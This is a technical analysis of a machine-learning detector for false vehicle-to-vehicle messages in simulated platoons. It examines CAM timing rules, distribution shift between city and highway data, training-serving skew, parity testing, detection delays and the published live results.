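In the platoon runs, a car starts misbehaving at a random moment, so its first false message is equally likely to fall at any of the five positions in a window. The window consists entirely of false messages only if that message comes first. In the other four cases, the window mixes true and false messages, and VeReMi lacks such windows. Franceschini's printed check for mixed windows in VeReMi covers only the constant position offset, so the data for other types of misbehavior might still contain some.

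Suppose a platoon car at 100 km/h stops updating its position after the third message of a window:

| Window | Position change in rows 1 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 2.8, 5.6, 8.3, 11.1 m |
| Mixed | 2.8, 5.6, 5.6, 5.6 m |
| Entirely false | 0, 0, 0, 0 m |

In training, every window labeled "constant position" looked like the last row. The mixed window starts like a genuine one and never differs from it by more than 5.6 m.

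Mixed windows can also make detection easier. Because their first message is genuine, a constant offset of 50 m appears as a sudden jump instead of canceling out. Franceschini counted on this jump when he left constant offsets out of the training data. But in the one case out of five where the attack starts with the first message of a window, neither that window nor any later one contains a jump, so under these assumptions the offset would never show up in the detector's input.

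Ghiro and colleagues later switched to sliding windows, which advance one message at a time. The first affected window then always contains four genuine messages and one false one, and the next three are also mixed. Every constant offset therefore produces a visible jump, but every attack also begins with mixed windows, which were absent from training. In their runs, the neural network usually needed five false messages to recognize the two replay attacks, which is consistent with it handling mixed windows poorly.

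### When a real car would send a CAM

Neither of the two message rates matches what the CAM standard prescribes. ETSI sets the interval between two messages at no less than 0.1 s and no more than 1 s. Within these limits, a car checks at least every 0.1 s whether it should send. It sends a new message if one of these values has changed enough since the last one:

- its heading, by more than 4°
- its position, by more than 4 m
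- its speed, by more than 0.5 m/s

The minimum interval between messages can be longer when the radio channel is crowded. If no value changes enough to trigger a message, the car keeps its most recent interval for up to three messages and then sends one a second.

At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 m/s, so it passes the 4 m mark after 0.144 s. If it checks every 0.1 s, it has moved 2.8 m at the first check and 5.6 m at the second, and it sends after 0.2 s. More frequent checks would bring the interval closer to 0.144 s. The rate is therefore between 5 and 7 messages a second. Other situations work out as follows, with a check every 0.1 s and a free channel:

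| Situation | What triggers the message | Interval | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing at a red light | The 1 s limit | 1 s | 0 m |
| Pulling away at 1 m/s² | Speed | 0.6 s | 0.2 m at first |
| Turning at 20 km/h, 30° a second | Heading | 0.2 s | 1.1 m |
| Steady 50 km/h | Position | 0.3 s | 4.2 m |
| Steady 100 km/h | Position | 0.2 s | 5.6 m |
| Steady 150 km/h | Position | 0.1 s | 4.2 m |

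VeReMi's message rate of 1 Hz is right for a car that is standing or crawling. A car would send messages at the platoon's rate of 10 Hz only at a steady speed above 144 km/h or during a sharp maneuver, such as braking harder than 5 m/s². Franceschini and colleagues chose 10 Hz because most cooperative driving applications rely on it. But a detector that also checks ordinary traffic around the platoon would receive messages at varying intervals.

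These rules provide much of the balance that Franceschini hoped to get from a higher rate. At steady speed, position triggers most messages, so a city car at 50 km/h and a highway car at 100 km/h move 4.2 and 5.6 m per message, a ratio of 1.3 instead of 5. The time between messages would also become useful because it would vary with speed and turning, but a detector trained at a fixed rate can't learn either pattern.

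Timing could reveal some faults. If a car's position reading froze while it drove straight at a steady 100 km/h, the position trigger would stop firing. The car would send three more messages at 0.2 s intervals and then drop to one a second. A car reporting 100 km/h only once a second would give an observer good reason for suspicion, but in both VeReMi and the platoon simulations the message interval is fixed.

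The rules may also cause message losses within platoons. In *On the performance of ETSI EN 302 637-2 CAM generation frequency management*, Lyamin, Vinel and Jonsson (2014) studied a draft of the standard and found that its performance could deteriorate over time for nearby vehicles with similar movements. A plausible reason is that cars that move alike also send messages at the same moments, so one message collision leads to more. The current standard requires each car to start its checks at a random moment, which should make simultaneous sending less likely.

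Real traffic would show which intervals between messages are common. *CAM’ Generation Frequencies, Trigger Distributions, and Pseudonym Changes* (Bauder et al., 2023) studies how often vehicles send CAMs and what triggers them. Ghiro and colleagues consider recorded messages necessary for calibrating simulated datasets realistically, and ask carmakers for them.

### Measuring the shift without labels

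With recorded messages from the target road, a team can measure the shift before anyone has labelled them. The simplest way is to compare one input at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this with cumulative distributions. For any value v, let F(v) be the share of windows whose input is at most v. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two datasets:

D = max over v of |F_train(v) − F_live(v)|

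D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For elapsed time in row 1, D is 1 because every live value is below every training value. The first change in position is always between about 2.6 and 2.9 m in genuine platoon windows. As an invented example, if 20% of city windows were below that range and 22% were below its upper end, the gap at the upper end would be 1 − 0.22 = 0.78.

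Statistical significance is a poor guide to whether a shift matters. With 10,000 independent windows from each dataset, a D of 0.02 is significant at the 5% level, although such a small difference may have no effect on the detector. Windows from the same car aren't independent, so the usual formula exaggerates the significance. The table also has 24 entries, and testing each at the 5% level would produce about one false positive even without any shift. Comparing the size of D with a familiar difference, such as the one between VeReMi's morning and afternoon traffic, is more useful.

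Testing one input at a time also misses changes in how the inputs relate to each other. If someone shuffled the speed columns among the windows, giving each car another car's speeds, every column would keep the same distribution. All 24 tests would detect no change, even though position and speed would no longer agree, and the detector looks for that disagreement.

A classifier can test all the inputs together. The team labels training windows 0 and live windows 1, takes equal numbers of each, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on unseen windows. If the datasets have the same distribution, the accuracy should be about 50%. On 1,000 independent test windows, accuracy above roughly 53% is unlikely to be due to chance. This test also needs a split grouped by car or simulation run, or the classifier can succeed by recognizing individual cars.

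On the Brescia data, this test would give 100% because a single threshold on elapsed time separates city from platoon. The team could learn more by repeating it in stages. Removing the elapsed-time column would show whether the other five columns also distinguish the datasets. Keeping only every tenth platoon message would put both datasets at 1 Hz, so any remaining difference would come from speed, turns and driving style. Each run would then yield only 24 windows per sender, but there are thousands of runs.

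The choice of windows also affects the comparison. If 80% of the training windows are false and almost all the live ones are genuine, the classifier can tell the two sets apart by the presence of attacks, and the result mixes label shift with the change of road. Where nearly all live traffic is likely to be genuine, it makes sense to compare it only with genuine training windows. In a simulation, where the labels are known, each type of misbehavior can be compared separately. Mixed windows also need a separate comparison, because they are too rare to affect an overall test. Franceschini's 9,600 runs with the detector switched on would supply about 7,700 of them.

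The Brescia papers discuss the differences between city and highway but don't report any of these tests.

### What a measured distance implies for errors

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of a binary classifier in new surroundings. Call the training distribution S and the live distribution T. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the share of inputs that a detector h labels wrongly under each. Then

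ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

The distance d depends on the set of detectors that training could have chosen from, for example all networks with the same architecture. Any two detectors in the set, h and h′, disagree on some fraction of training inputs and some fraction of live inputs. The distance is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error, ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), that any single detector h* in the set could achieve. It is large when no detector in the set can do well on both training and live inputs.

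The proof takes three steps, starting from that best detector h*:

1. If h is wrong on a live input, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on live inputs.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on training inputs.
3. When they disagree on a training input, one of them must be wrong. So their disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

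Adding these up gives the bound.

For the Brescia detector, the first term is about 0.01, its offline error in binary detection. The second is probably close to its maximum. A second network could copy the first but reverse its answer whenever the last elapsed time is below half a second. The two would agree on every city window and disagree on every platoon window, which would make d equal to 2. If the architecture can represent such a pair, the bound allows a live error of 1.01 + λ, which is more than 100% and therefore no limit at all. The accuracy of the classifier that separates the two datasets is a rough guide to d, with 50% corresponding to about 0 and 100% to 2.

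The results in Franceschini and colleagues' runs were far better than the bound, with no false alarms and about 2% of misbehavior undetected. The bound covers the worst pair of networks, whereas the trained network may give little weight to the inputs that changed. For example, if its weights for elapsed time were zero, that column could take any value without affecting any label. Inputs can also change a lot without crossing the boundary between two labels, as the larger random positions on the simulated highway do.

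A small distance doesn't guarantee a small error either. Suppose both datasets used the same message interval, 5% of city windows contained cars at red lights, and 5% of live windows contained frozen positions at constant speed. No test on the inputs could tell these two groups apart, yet they need opposite labels. Any detector would be wrong about one of them, so λ would be at least 0.05. Measuring λ requires labels from live driving.

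The bound also weights every window equally. A follower that receives 240 windows in a run gets at most one mixed window. A detector that failed on every mixed window and no others would have an error of about 0.3%, but it would miss its first chance to raise the alarm in four out of five runs.

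## Moving the detector into the vehicle's software

A car can use the detector only if its software turns incoming messages into the same 24 numbers that the training program would have produced. Web service engineers call a mismatch between the two programs' outputs "training-serving skew", where "serving" means using a trained model on live data.

Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, an older guide from Google, defines skew broadly as a difference in performance between training and live use, with three causes: different handling of the data, a change in the data themselves, and a feedback loop. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) defines it more narrowly as a discrepancy between input values in training and production. The narrower definition fits a move from one program to another. *TensorFlow Estimators* (2017) listed skew among the main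 sources of error in production systems, and it is still common. According to *USDB* (2026), recommendation models at ByteDance often improve in offline training and then do worse in live tests, and a primary reason is that the two settings supply different input sequences.

### From radio message to alarm

In the Brescia simulations, every car runs a C++ application inside Plexe, the platoon simulator. The network and the scaler are Python objects, so Franceschini connected the two languages with pybind11, a library that lets a C++ program hold Python objects and call their functions. When the application starts, it loads the trained network from one file and the saved scaler from another. A message then goes through these steps:

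1. Plexe passes the received message to the application's message handler.
2. The application looks up the sender's identity number. If it has no stored message from that sender, it keeps this one as the reference and waits for the next.
3. For the second to fifth messages, it subtracts the reference, calls the Python scaler on the resulting row and stores the row under the sender's number.
4. After the fifth message, it passes the four rows to the network, which returns nine scores.
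5. If the highest score belongs to any label except "genuine", the car starts its emergency response. Otherwise it drives on. The application clears the sender's data, and the next message becomes the new reference.

The vehicle code processes messages as they arrive, whereas the training program could sort them by sending time first. The vehicle code also discards an incomplete buffer after a timeout. Franceschini and colleagues don't give the timeout's length, and they report no such limit for the training windows.

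The published descriptions are not enough to rebuild the detector exactly. In the thesis, the C++ structure for a message takes six values, but the printed line that fills it passes only five, including a heading that the structure doesn't contain. This code would not compile, so the simulations must have used a different version. Passing six values in the wrong order would compile without an error, because all six have the same numeric type.

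The paper's example table shows negative changes in position for a car driving forwards, although its row labels describe each change as the later message minus the first. The table also gives an acceleration change of 1 m/s² in every row, although the car accelerates steadily. Subtraction would give 0, unless the car began to accelerate just after the first message.

### Faults that change the inputs

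Most translation faults leave a recognizable pattern:

| Fault | Effect on the inputs | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in km/h instead of m/s | Speed changes are 3.6 times too large | The same ratio in every window where speed changes |
| x and y swapped for speed only | Position changes along one axis and speed along the other | Errors that depend on the direction of travel |
| Position subtracted the wrong way round | Right size, wrong sign | In a steady platoon, windows that resemble a car driving the other way |
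| Time measured from the previous message | 0.1 s in every row instead of 0.1 to 0.4 s | The first row agrees with training code, the other three don't |
| Late messages left out of order | Elapsed time decreases within a window | Occasional errors, probably more on a busy channel |
| Lost message replaced by a copy of the last one | Position stands still for one row | Alarms that increase with message loss |
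| Large coordinates in single precision | Positions rounded to coarse steps | Jitter that grows with distance from the map's origin |

Real CAMs make axis faults more likely because they contain a speed and a compass heading instead of x and y components. Compass angles are measured clockwise from north, while the usual formulas for x and y use angles measured anticlockwise from east. A program that uses the compass heading in these formulas without converting it puts a northbound car's speed on the x-axis.

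The rounding fault can be large. On a national map grid, a car may be 5,000 km from the origin, where adjacent single-precision numbers are 0.5 m apart, while a platoon car moves only 2.8 m between messages. The Brescia structure avoids this fault by storing double-precision numbers.

If the scaler were left out, the mistake should be easy to notice. The earlier rough estimate put the standard deviation of the position columns at about 180 m in training, so the network should receive 0.06 for a platoon car that has moved 11.1 m. Without the scaler it receives 11.1, which in training would have corresponded to a jump of about 2 km. A detector with this fault would probably raise alarms about genuine cars immediately, but the Brescia runs had no false alarms.

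Refitting the scaler on live data is harder to notice because the column means and standard deviations would match those from training perfectly even while the labels got worse. If no messages are missing, elapsed times of 0.1 to 0.4 s become −1.34 to +1.34, exactly as in training, and the mismatch in message rate seems to disappear. But if the platoon drives along the x-axis, a genuine car's last position change also becomes +1.34, which represents about 240 m on the training scale.

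The sign of the acceleration could cause skew even if the vehicle code were correct. Franceschini's training code gets the sign wrong when the heading and the acceleration fall on opposite sides of 0°. If the vehicle code reads a signed acceleration directly from the message, a car heading roughly east and speeding up at 0.5 m/s² could have a value of −0.5 in the training data and +0.5 on the road. Copying the error into the vehicle code would remove the difference, but correcting the training code and retraining the network would be better.

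A buffer can also remain after a car changes the identity in its messages, which real cars do from time to time to protect privacy. If a car does this after three messages, it leaves a partly filled buffer, and its next message starts a new one. If the old buffer never expires and another car later uses the same identity, the detector takes the difference between messages from two cars, perhaps sent minutes apart. The result may look like a random position and trigger a false alarm. These false alarms would cluster around cars that had just come into range or changed identity.

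A timeout solves that problem, but it doesn't stop an attacker who changes identity after every four messages, because no buffer would ever fill and the network would never run. VeReMi includes attacks that change identity with every message, but Franceschini and colleagues left such attacks out because signatures and certificates normally counter them.

### The parity test

A parity test runs the same stored messages through both programs and compares the results. *ML-EXray* (2021) is an earlier tool of this kind for models on small devices. It replays data through the device's software and a reference version, compares their accuracy, and, if accuracy has dropped, goes through the network layer by layer to find where they diverge. For the Brescia detector, the procedure could be:

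1. Freeze the network, the scaler file and both programs, and record their versions. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back such parts together, because an older network may need older transformations.
2. Choose a log of raw messages in order of arrival, with arrival times. It should include every direction of travel, every type of misbehavior, lost and late messages, and a change of identity. A log that someone has already sorted by sending time would hide faults in message order.
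3. Feed the messages to the vehicle's message handler, and set its clock from the log so that timeouts work. Turn off the emergency response but leave the detector on. The Brescia application skips the prediction when its defense is off, so it would need a separate switch.
4. For each window, have both programs record the five message numbers, the differences, the scaled table, the nine scores and the label.
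5. Compare these in the same order and stop at the first mismatch. Different message numbers mean a fault in the buffers. Different differences mean a fault in units, axes or subtraction. If only the scaled values differ, the scaler or the column order is wrong, and if only the scores differ, the fault is in the network file or the software that runs it.

The message numbers have to match exactly, except in windows that the vehicle's timeout discards on purpose. For the differences, a tolerance of 1 mm in position and 1 mm/s in speed is easy to meet in double precision. It is better to set this limit before scaling, because with a standard deviation of 180 m, a tolerance of 0.01 on the scaled values would allow an error of 1.8 m, more than half the distance a platoon car moves between messages.

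If both programs run the network in single precision, 0.0001 is a reasonable starting tolerance for differences in the scores. The labels should then agree unless the two highest scores are almost equal. A network converted to lower precision can't be expected to meet this limit, so the team should instead count how many decisions change. If none of 30,000 independent windows switches between "genuine" and misbehavior, the true rate of such changes is below about 0.01% with 95% confidence.

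Comparing scores also helps when a team changes software libraries. Franceschini ran the network in Keras, while the later paper uses PyTorch. PyTorch classifiers often return raw scores that don't add up to 1. The highest score still gives the same label, but an alarm threshold of 0.9 would no longer mean the same thing.

Passing this test rules out translation faults for the kinds of messages in the log. If the detector then performs worse on the road, the team can look for the cause in the traffic, the attacks, the timing or the scoring. But the test can't detect a fault that both programs share, so the acceleration fault would pass if the C++ code contained it too. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) warns that faults in input code can be almost impossible to detect once they affect both training and test data.

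Working out a few windows by hand can reveal such shared faults. The earlier example of a car that gains 1 m/s every second would suit this because its position changes are easy to calculate. Repeating it with a heading of 1° and an acceleration pointing to 359° would expose the sign error. The replay also can't show how cars would react to alarms or whether the processor would keep up on a busy road.

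Using the same program in training and live use avoids much of this work. *Reshaping the SDLC* recommends shared transformation code, and *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) describes a job-matching system that uses one versioned configuration for both training and live use. The Brescia application already calls Python for the scaler and the network, so it could also send the five raw messages to the function that prepared the training windows. In a vehicle without Python, the subtraction and scaling could become the first layers of the exported network.

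Zinkevich advises saving the inputs computed during live use and training on those. *USDB* describes a system that saves only each user's most recent actions and some timestamps, then rebuilds the rest from stored history. That system has to filter out records that arrived too late for the live model to use. A car could save all the inputs, since 24 four-byte numbers twice a second come to 192 bytes a second per sender. It should also keep some raw messages, because a fault in the input code would affect the saved inputs too.

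### The delay budget

At 10 Hz, a jumping window of five messages produces a label every 0.5 s. The label comes 0.4 s after the first false message if that message is first in its window, and immediately, apart from computing time, if it is fifth. The delay averages 0.2 s over the five positions. Franceschini and colleagues give 0.25 s because they count from the start of the attack, which is on average 0.05 s before the first false message.

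These times assume that one false message is enough for the network to recognize misbehavior. If it needs more, the budget grows:

| False messages needed in the window | Jumping, average | Jumping, longest | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0 s |
| 2 | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| 3 | 0.4 s | 0.6 s | 0.2 s |
| 4 | 0.5 s | 0.7 s | 0.3 s |
| 5 | 0.6 s | 0.8 s | 0.4 s |

Sliding windows save 0.2 s on average, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 m, but they require ten classifications a second for each sender instead of two. Each new window also has a new reference message, so the application can't reuse rows it has already scaled. It has to keep the last five raw messages and recompute all four rows for each window, which comes to 40 rows a second instead of 8.

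All these times depend on the message rate and double at five messages a second, which the CAM rules can produce at this speed. A message lost before the detector's window fills adds another interval.

Besides waiting for messages, the detector needs time to compute, which a simulation can leave out. OMNeT++, the network simulator that Plexe builds on, moves its clock from one scheduled event to the next. A Python call that takes 50 ms of real time therefore takes no simulated time unless the programmer adds a delay, and the published Brescia algorithm contains none. Reaction times measured this way include the wait for messages but not the computation.

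### AIMformer on an embedded computer

In *Attention in Motion*, Kalogiannis, Hussain and colleagues (2025) measured the computing time of their detector, AIMformer, on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small developer computer with a graphics processor. AIMformer is a transformer for platoons. Its inputs come from the vehicle's own sensors, so it detects false messages by their effect on the car's movement and needs no buffer for each sender. Each input window covers ten time steps, or 1 s, and advances by 0.1 s. The group trained a "global" model on data from all the cars and "individual" models for single positions in the platoon.

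The models were converted to three formats, of which TensorFlow Lite (TFLite) was the fastest. With weights rounded to 8-bit integers, it took 0.13 ms for an individual model and 0.26 ms for the global one. TensorRT took about 0.4 ms for an individual model and 0.75 to 0.8 ms for the global one. ONNX took 10 ms for an individual model on the graphics processor, and about 50 to 600 ms on the main processor. Rounding also reduced the global model from 12.3 to 1.7 MB.

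A classification time of less than a millisecond makes no practical difference to an average wait of 200 ms. *Feature Freshness Budgets* likewise cites measurements in which most of the delay in windowed data streams came from waiting for the window to close. But a classification time of 600 ms would quadruple the Brescia detector's average delay, and even 10 ms can be too slow for a car with many neighbors. If a car checks 20 senders at 10 Hz and handles classifications one at a time, it has 5 ms for each with sliding windows and 25 ms with jumping windows.

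These figures are only a rough guide for the Brescia network, which has about 311,000 weights, compared with 530,000 in an individual AIMformer model. They are also averages over 1,000 runs, whereas meeting a safety deadline depends on the slowest runs.

Kalogiannis and colleagues checked for lost accuracy by comparing the TFLite models' ROC curves before and after rounding. These curves plot recall against the false alarm rate at every alarm threshold. For the individual models, the area under the curve was the same to two decimals in all twelve combinations of three cars and four controllers. The published comparison doesn't cover ONNX or TensorRT.

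The area under the curve depends only on how the scores rank the windows, so it can stay the same while the alarms change. If rounding raised every score by 0.05, the area would not change, but with an alarm threshold of 0.6, windows that used to score between 0.55 and 0.6 would now trigger alarms. A parity test at the chosen threshold would reveal this.

The test data included the same four controllers as the training data, and the study reports no test on a controller or maneuver held out from training. The global model's precision fell to 0.59 under one of these familiar controllers, so about four in ten alarms were false, although its accuracy was 0.89. Conversion could also do more harm on unfamiliar inputs, because some 8-bit formats set the range of values in advance from sample data and clip anything outside it. Two inputs that the original network could tell apart may then become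 identical.

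## Testing the detector while vehicles drive on its output

A parity test doesn't measure how well the detector works on a new road, or what happens when its alarms make cars slow down. Adding these changes to a simulation one at a time lets a team measure how much each one lowers the detector's score. Going straight from the offline test to a simulation in which everything is new would show only the total drop.

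### Changing one thing at a time

Each test in this sequence keeps the setup of the previous one and changes one part of it. The scores are invented.

| Test | What changes | Score | Likely cause of a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Starting point | 95% | |
| Grouped split | Test windows come from cars or times held out from training | 91% | Near copies of training windows had raised the first score |
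| Log replay | The vehicle's software processes the same held-out messages | 91% | Translation faults, timeouts, message order |
| New scenario, alarms ignored | Road, message rate and attacks | 72% | Distribution shift |
| Closed loop | Cars act on the alarms | 70% | The cars' reactions produce messages that the network handles badly |

In this example, 4 of the 25 lost points were not a real loss. The new scenario caused a loss of 19 points, the reactions to alarms caused a loss of 2, and the software caused none. A team that ran only the first and last tests might attribute all 25 to the highway.

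The differences between test results are meaningful only if every test uses the same scoring rule and the same mix of attacks. The grouped split requires a newly trained network, because the old one was trained on data from some of the test cars. Once the new network is trained, the weights, the scaler and the alarm threshold have to stay fixed.

The fourth test still changes several things together, so it helps to introduce the new message rate, road and attack code one at a time. The order can affect how much each change appears to matter. Suppose a new road alone lowers the detector's score by 5 points, new attack code alone lowers it by 5, and the two together lower it by 20. Whichever is introduced second will then appear to lower it by 15. Testing all four combinations of old and new road with old and new attack code would reveal this.

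If the follower ignores the alarms during a dangerous attack, it drives on false messages and may crash soon after the attack starts, so the run yields few misbehaving windows. One solution is to let the follower drive on true values while its detector receives the false ones. A 120 s platoon run in which the attack starts after 30 s then yields 180 misbehaving windows.

Until the first alarm, a closed-loop run is the same as a run that ignores alarms, if both use the same random seed and the cars drive on the same messages, because the detector hasn't influenced anything yet. So the closed loop can only add information about what happens after that alarm, such as whether the cars' reactions trigger more alarms and whether the cars avoid a crash.

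### Measures for a moving vehicle

A live test needs time-based measures. For a deadline t, let D(t) be the share of misbehaving runs in which the first alarm comes no later than t after the first false message. As t grows, D(t) levels off at the share of misbehaving runs that the detector ever catches.

Suppose that in 100 runs, the alarm comes after 0.2 s in 80, after 0.7 s in 10, after 4 s in 4, and never in 6. Then D(1 s) is 90% and the curve levels off at 94%. The average reaction time over the 94 runs with an alarm is 0.41 s. If the detector had missed the four slow cases, the average would improve to 0.26 s. An average reaction time is therefore misleading without the share of missed attacks.

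An alarm before the first false message is a false alarm, and runs with one need to be counted separately. Otherwise, a detector that always raised an alarm would get a perfect D(t). The deadline should depend on how quickly an attack becomes dangerous, which can be measured as the time from the first false message to the collision in runs where cars act on the false messages and ignore the alarms.

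The hourly false alarm rate is more informative than the rate per window. A detector that classifies w windows a second and wrongly flags a share p of the genuine ones produces 3,600 × w × p false alarms an hour. At two windows a second, the Brescia network's offline rate of 1.1% would mean 79 false alarms an hour from a single sender.

The last measure is the share of runs that end in a collision. Near misses add detail, and a common way to count them uses time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 15 m behind another and 10 m/s faster has a time to collision of 1.5 s.

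### The Brescia campaign

The Brescia group ran only the first and last tests in this sequence. The live campaign used platoons of 4, 8 and 16 cars in Plexe, with one car misbehaving in each run. In the platoons of 4 and 8, it could be any car except the last, whose messages no other car uses. In the platoons of 16, it was either the leader or the eighth car, to save computing time. This gave 3 + 7 + 2 = 12 combinations of platoon size and position. With eight types of misbehavior and 100 repetitions of each combination, the campaign had 9,600 runs with the detector and its emergency response on, and 9,600 with both off.

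Platoon size had little effect on detection. Franceschini reports average detection rates between 98.1% and 99.9% for the 12 combinations, with no clear trend. This is expected because each follower checks only the car in front, and all the cars drive in nearly the same way. Testing three sizes was therefore closer to repeating one test than to running three different tests.

There are two sets of results, and they don't come from the same campaign. The attacks started at different times, and the software differed too, as earlier sections described. Franceschini counted an attack as detected if an alarm came within two windows, or 1 s. Franceschini and colleagues mention no deadline. They do state that all the undetected cases were data replay, which makes it possible to work out their rate for each type:

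| Misbehavior | Offline, per window | Franceschini, live within 1 s | Franceschini and colleagues, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant position | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Random position | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Position offset | 99.5% | 98.25% | 100% |
| Random speed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Speed offset | 99.8% | 95.17% | 100% |
| Eventual stop | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Disruptive | 100% | 99.83% | 100% |
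| Data replay | 94.0% | 97.92% | about 84% |
| Average | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.0% |

All figures are for binary detection. The offline column comes from the confusion matrix of Franceschini and colleagues, so the fairest comparison is with their live result, 98.03%. On average, detection fell by only about one point from city data to the highway.

Most alarms in this second campaign came about 0.25 s after the attack began, so the first available window was usually enough to detect it. The distribution of detection delays had a longer tail on the slow side, and three replay attacks took 3.9, 4.0 and 4.4 s to detect.

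By contrast, type classification accuracy in Franceschini's campaign fell from almost 94% offline to an average of around 50%, where guessing among eight types would give 12.5%. Scores stayed good for constant position, random speed and speed offset. The network hardly ever recognized eventual stop or disruptive attacks, and it labelled many attacks of other types as data replay. Franceschini and colleagues report no live results by type, so the evidence for this drop comes from one campaign.

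### What the two scores still don't share

The live test is more lenient in one respect because it scores whole runs instead of windows, which gives the detector at least two chances to recognize each attack. If the detector missed 6% of replay windows at random, it would miss two in a row only 0.36% of the time.

But it is also stricter, because the first window after onset usually mixes genuine and false messages, and the network never trained on such windows. These two differences push the score in opposite directions, and the published results don't show which has the larger effect.

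The detector also stopped after its first alarm, so a run in which it recognized the first false window but would have missed the rest has the same score as a run in which it would have recognized them all. This makes no difference to a car that leaves the platoon at the first alarm, but it matters for judging how well the network handles highway data, because the jump at the start of an attack is a clue that most later windows lack.

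Stopping at the first alarm also means the campaign never tested the detector on the driving that its alarms cause. Only the collision results depend on the closed loop. The detection rates and reaction times would have been the same if the cars had ignored the alarms, at least for the first car to raise one.

### Why genuine driving caused no false alarms

In both campaigns, the detector never raised an alarm before the attack began. Franceschini counts 886,956 genuine "messages" over all the runs, but this is closer to the expected number of windows. Attacks started after 47.5 s on average, so one follower per run would classify about 912,000 windows in 9,600 runs and receive five times as many messages.

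If these were windows, they cover about 123 hours of listening to a single sender. The offline false alarm rate of 1.1% would have produced nearly 9,800 false alarms. The live result is so much better than the offline one that it needs explaining, especially since the network had not been trained on highway data.

One reason is that the platoons drove very uniformly. The leader's 10 s speed cycle lasts exactly 20 windows, so each follower received almost the same 20 windows over and over. The 123 hours contain about 44,000 repetitions of this cycle and no junctions, traffic jams or sudden braking.

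The platoon also lacked the situations that caused false alarms offline, since none of its cars ever stopped. Nearly half of those false alarms had the label "eventual stop", and a likely source is cars standing at traffic lights, whose position and speed don't change.

The simulated data may also have been cleaner, since neither account of the live campaign lists sensor errors among its settings. Kalogiannis, Khodaei and colleagues (2022), in *Attack Impact and Misbehavior Detection in Vehicular Platoons*, also simulated platoons that send ten messages a second, but they added position errors of up to 1 m. With those errors, a car that moves 2.8 m between messages could appear to have moved anywhere from 0.8 to 4.8 m. VeReMi's newer version also contains sensor errors, but its cars send only one message a second, so the errors are small compared with the distance a moving car covers between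 messages.

Perfect live results on easy data are therefore weak evidence that the network generalizes. A better test would include a platoon that brakes hard, lets another car in and passes through a traffic jam. Kalogiannis and colleagues tested an existing detector based on a Kalman filter, which predicts a car's movement and compares it with the reported values, and found that it always produced false positives during such maneuvers. Their own detector, a statistical model that also learned what maneuvers look like, reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 87% over the platoon's whole life. That is well below the Brescia scores, but the test was much harder, with four controllers, speeds from 50 to 150 km/h and cars joining and leaving mid-platoon.

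### Data replay

The average changed little, but the result for data replay changed more. A miss rate of 1.97% over all attacks is about 189 of 9,600 runs. If all of those misses were replay attacks, the detector missed nearly 16% of the 1,200 replay runs, compared with 6% of the replay windows offline. Franceschini's campaign had only 25 misses in 1,200, despite a 1 s deadline.

In the 189 misses, something must have made the whole series of windows look genuine. An attack that begins after 22.5 s leaves time for 195 windows before the run ends, unless the cars crash first. If the detector missed each window independently with a probability of 6%, it would almost never miss all 195.

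The missing jump could well explain the undetected replay attacks. If a replay attack starts with the first message of a window, the subtraction removes the jump in position. With all five starting positions equally likely, this would happen in 20% of the runs, enough to account for the 16% that went undetected. Disruptive attacks switch to a random neighbor with every message, so they produce jumps throughout, and the detector caught all of them in this campaign.

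This might also explain why Franceschini had so few misses. He drew the start time in whole seconds, and a second contains exactly two windows. Every attack would therefore have started at the same position in a window, unless the time of the sender's first message varied from run to run or messages got lost. If that position wasn't the first, every replay attack would have included a visible jump.

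Nobody seems to have checked this, but a team could easily do so by running 100 replay attacks for each of the five starting positions. If nearly all the misses occurred when the attack started with the first message of a window, the starting position would be the cause, and sliding windows would remove the problem. If the misses were spread evenly, the cause would have to be in the replayed data. The alarms after about 4 s also need explaining, because about eight windows had passed by then and the jump at the start can't have triggered them.

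### Two explanations for the wrong types

Franceschini says the network misidentified so many attack types because his rebuilt attacks differed from VeReMi's and because the highway produced different data from the city. Both reasons are plausible, but every live run combined the rebuilt attacks with the highway, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

The pattern of errors gives some support to the first explanation. The three types with good scores stayed fairly close to their originals after the subtraction, while random position, position offset, eventual stop and disruptive attacks changed more. But the position data also changed with the road and the message rate, so the second explanation could account for part of the pattern.

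Mixed windows are a third possible cause, because the type was judged right or wrong from the first alarm alone, and that alarm usually came from the window in which the attack began.

An experiment could separate these causes by combining each version of the attacks with each kind of traffic:

| | VeReMi's version of the attacks | Brescia version |
|---|---|---|
| City traffic | Close to the training data | Effect of rebuilding the attacks |
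| Highway platoon | Effect of the road and message rate | The existing campaign |

With eight types and 100 repetitions, the four combinations need 3,200 runs, a third as many as Franceschini ran with the detector on. The detector would have to keep labelling after its first alarm. Comparing the first window with the later ones would then show the effect of mixed windows without extra runs.

Franceschini concludes that a response tailored to each type of misbehavior and usable in all traffic conditions is impossible, even with more sophisticated AI. He argues that a real car can always misbehave slightly differently from the training examples. That is a fair objection to relying on the labels, but his experiment doesn't show that the task is impossible. He tested one small network, trained on data from one city, and didn't try retraining it with highway data or with windows in which an attack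 begins.

### Collisions

In the second campaign, turning on the detector and its response cut the share of runs that ended in a collision from 58% to 2%. Franceschini reports a collision rate of 0.77% with the defense on and a reduction of 98.62%, which implies a rate of about 56% without it. The defense prevented nearly all the collisions in both campaigns, despite the differences in replay detection.

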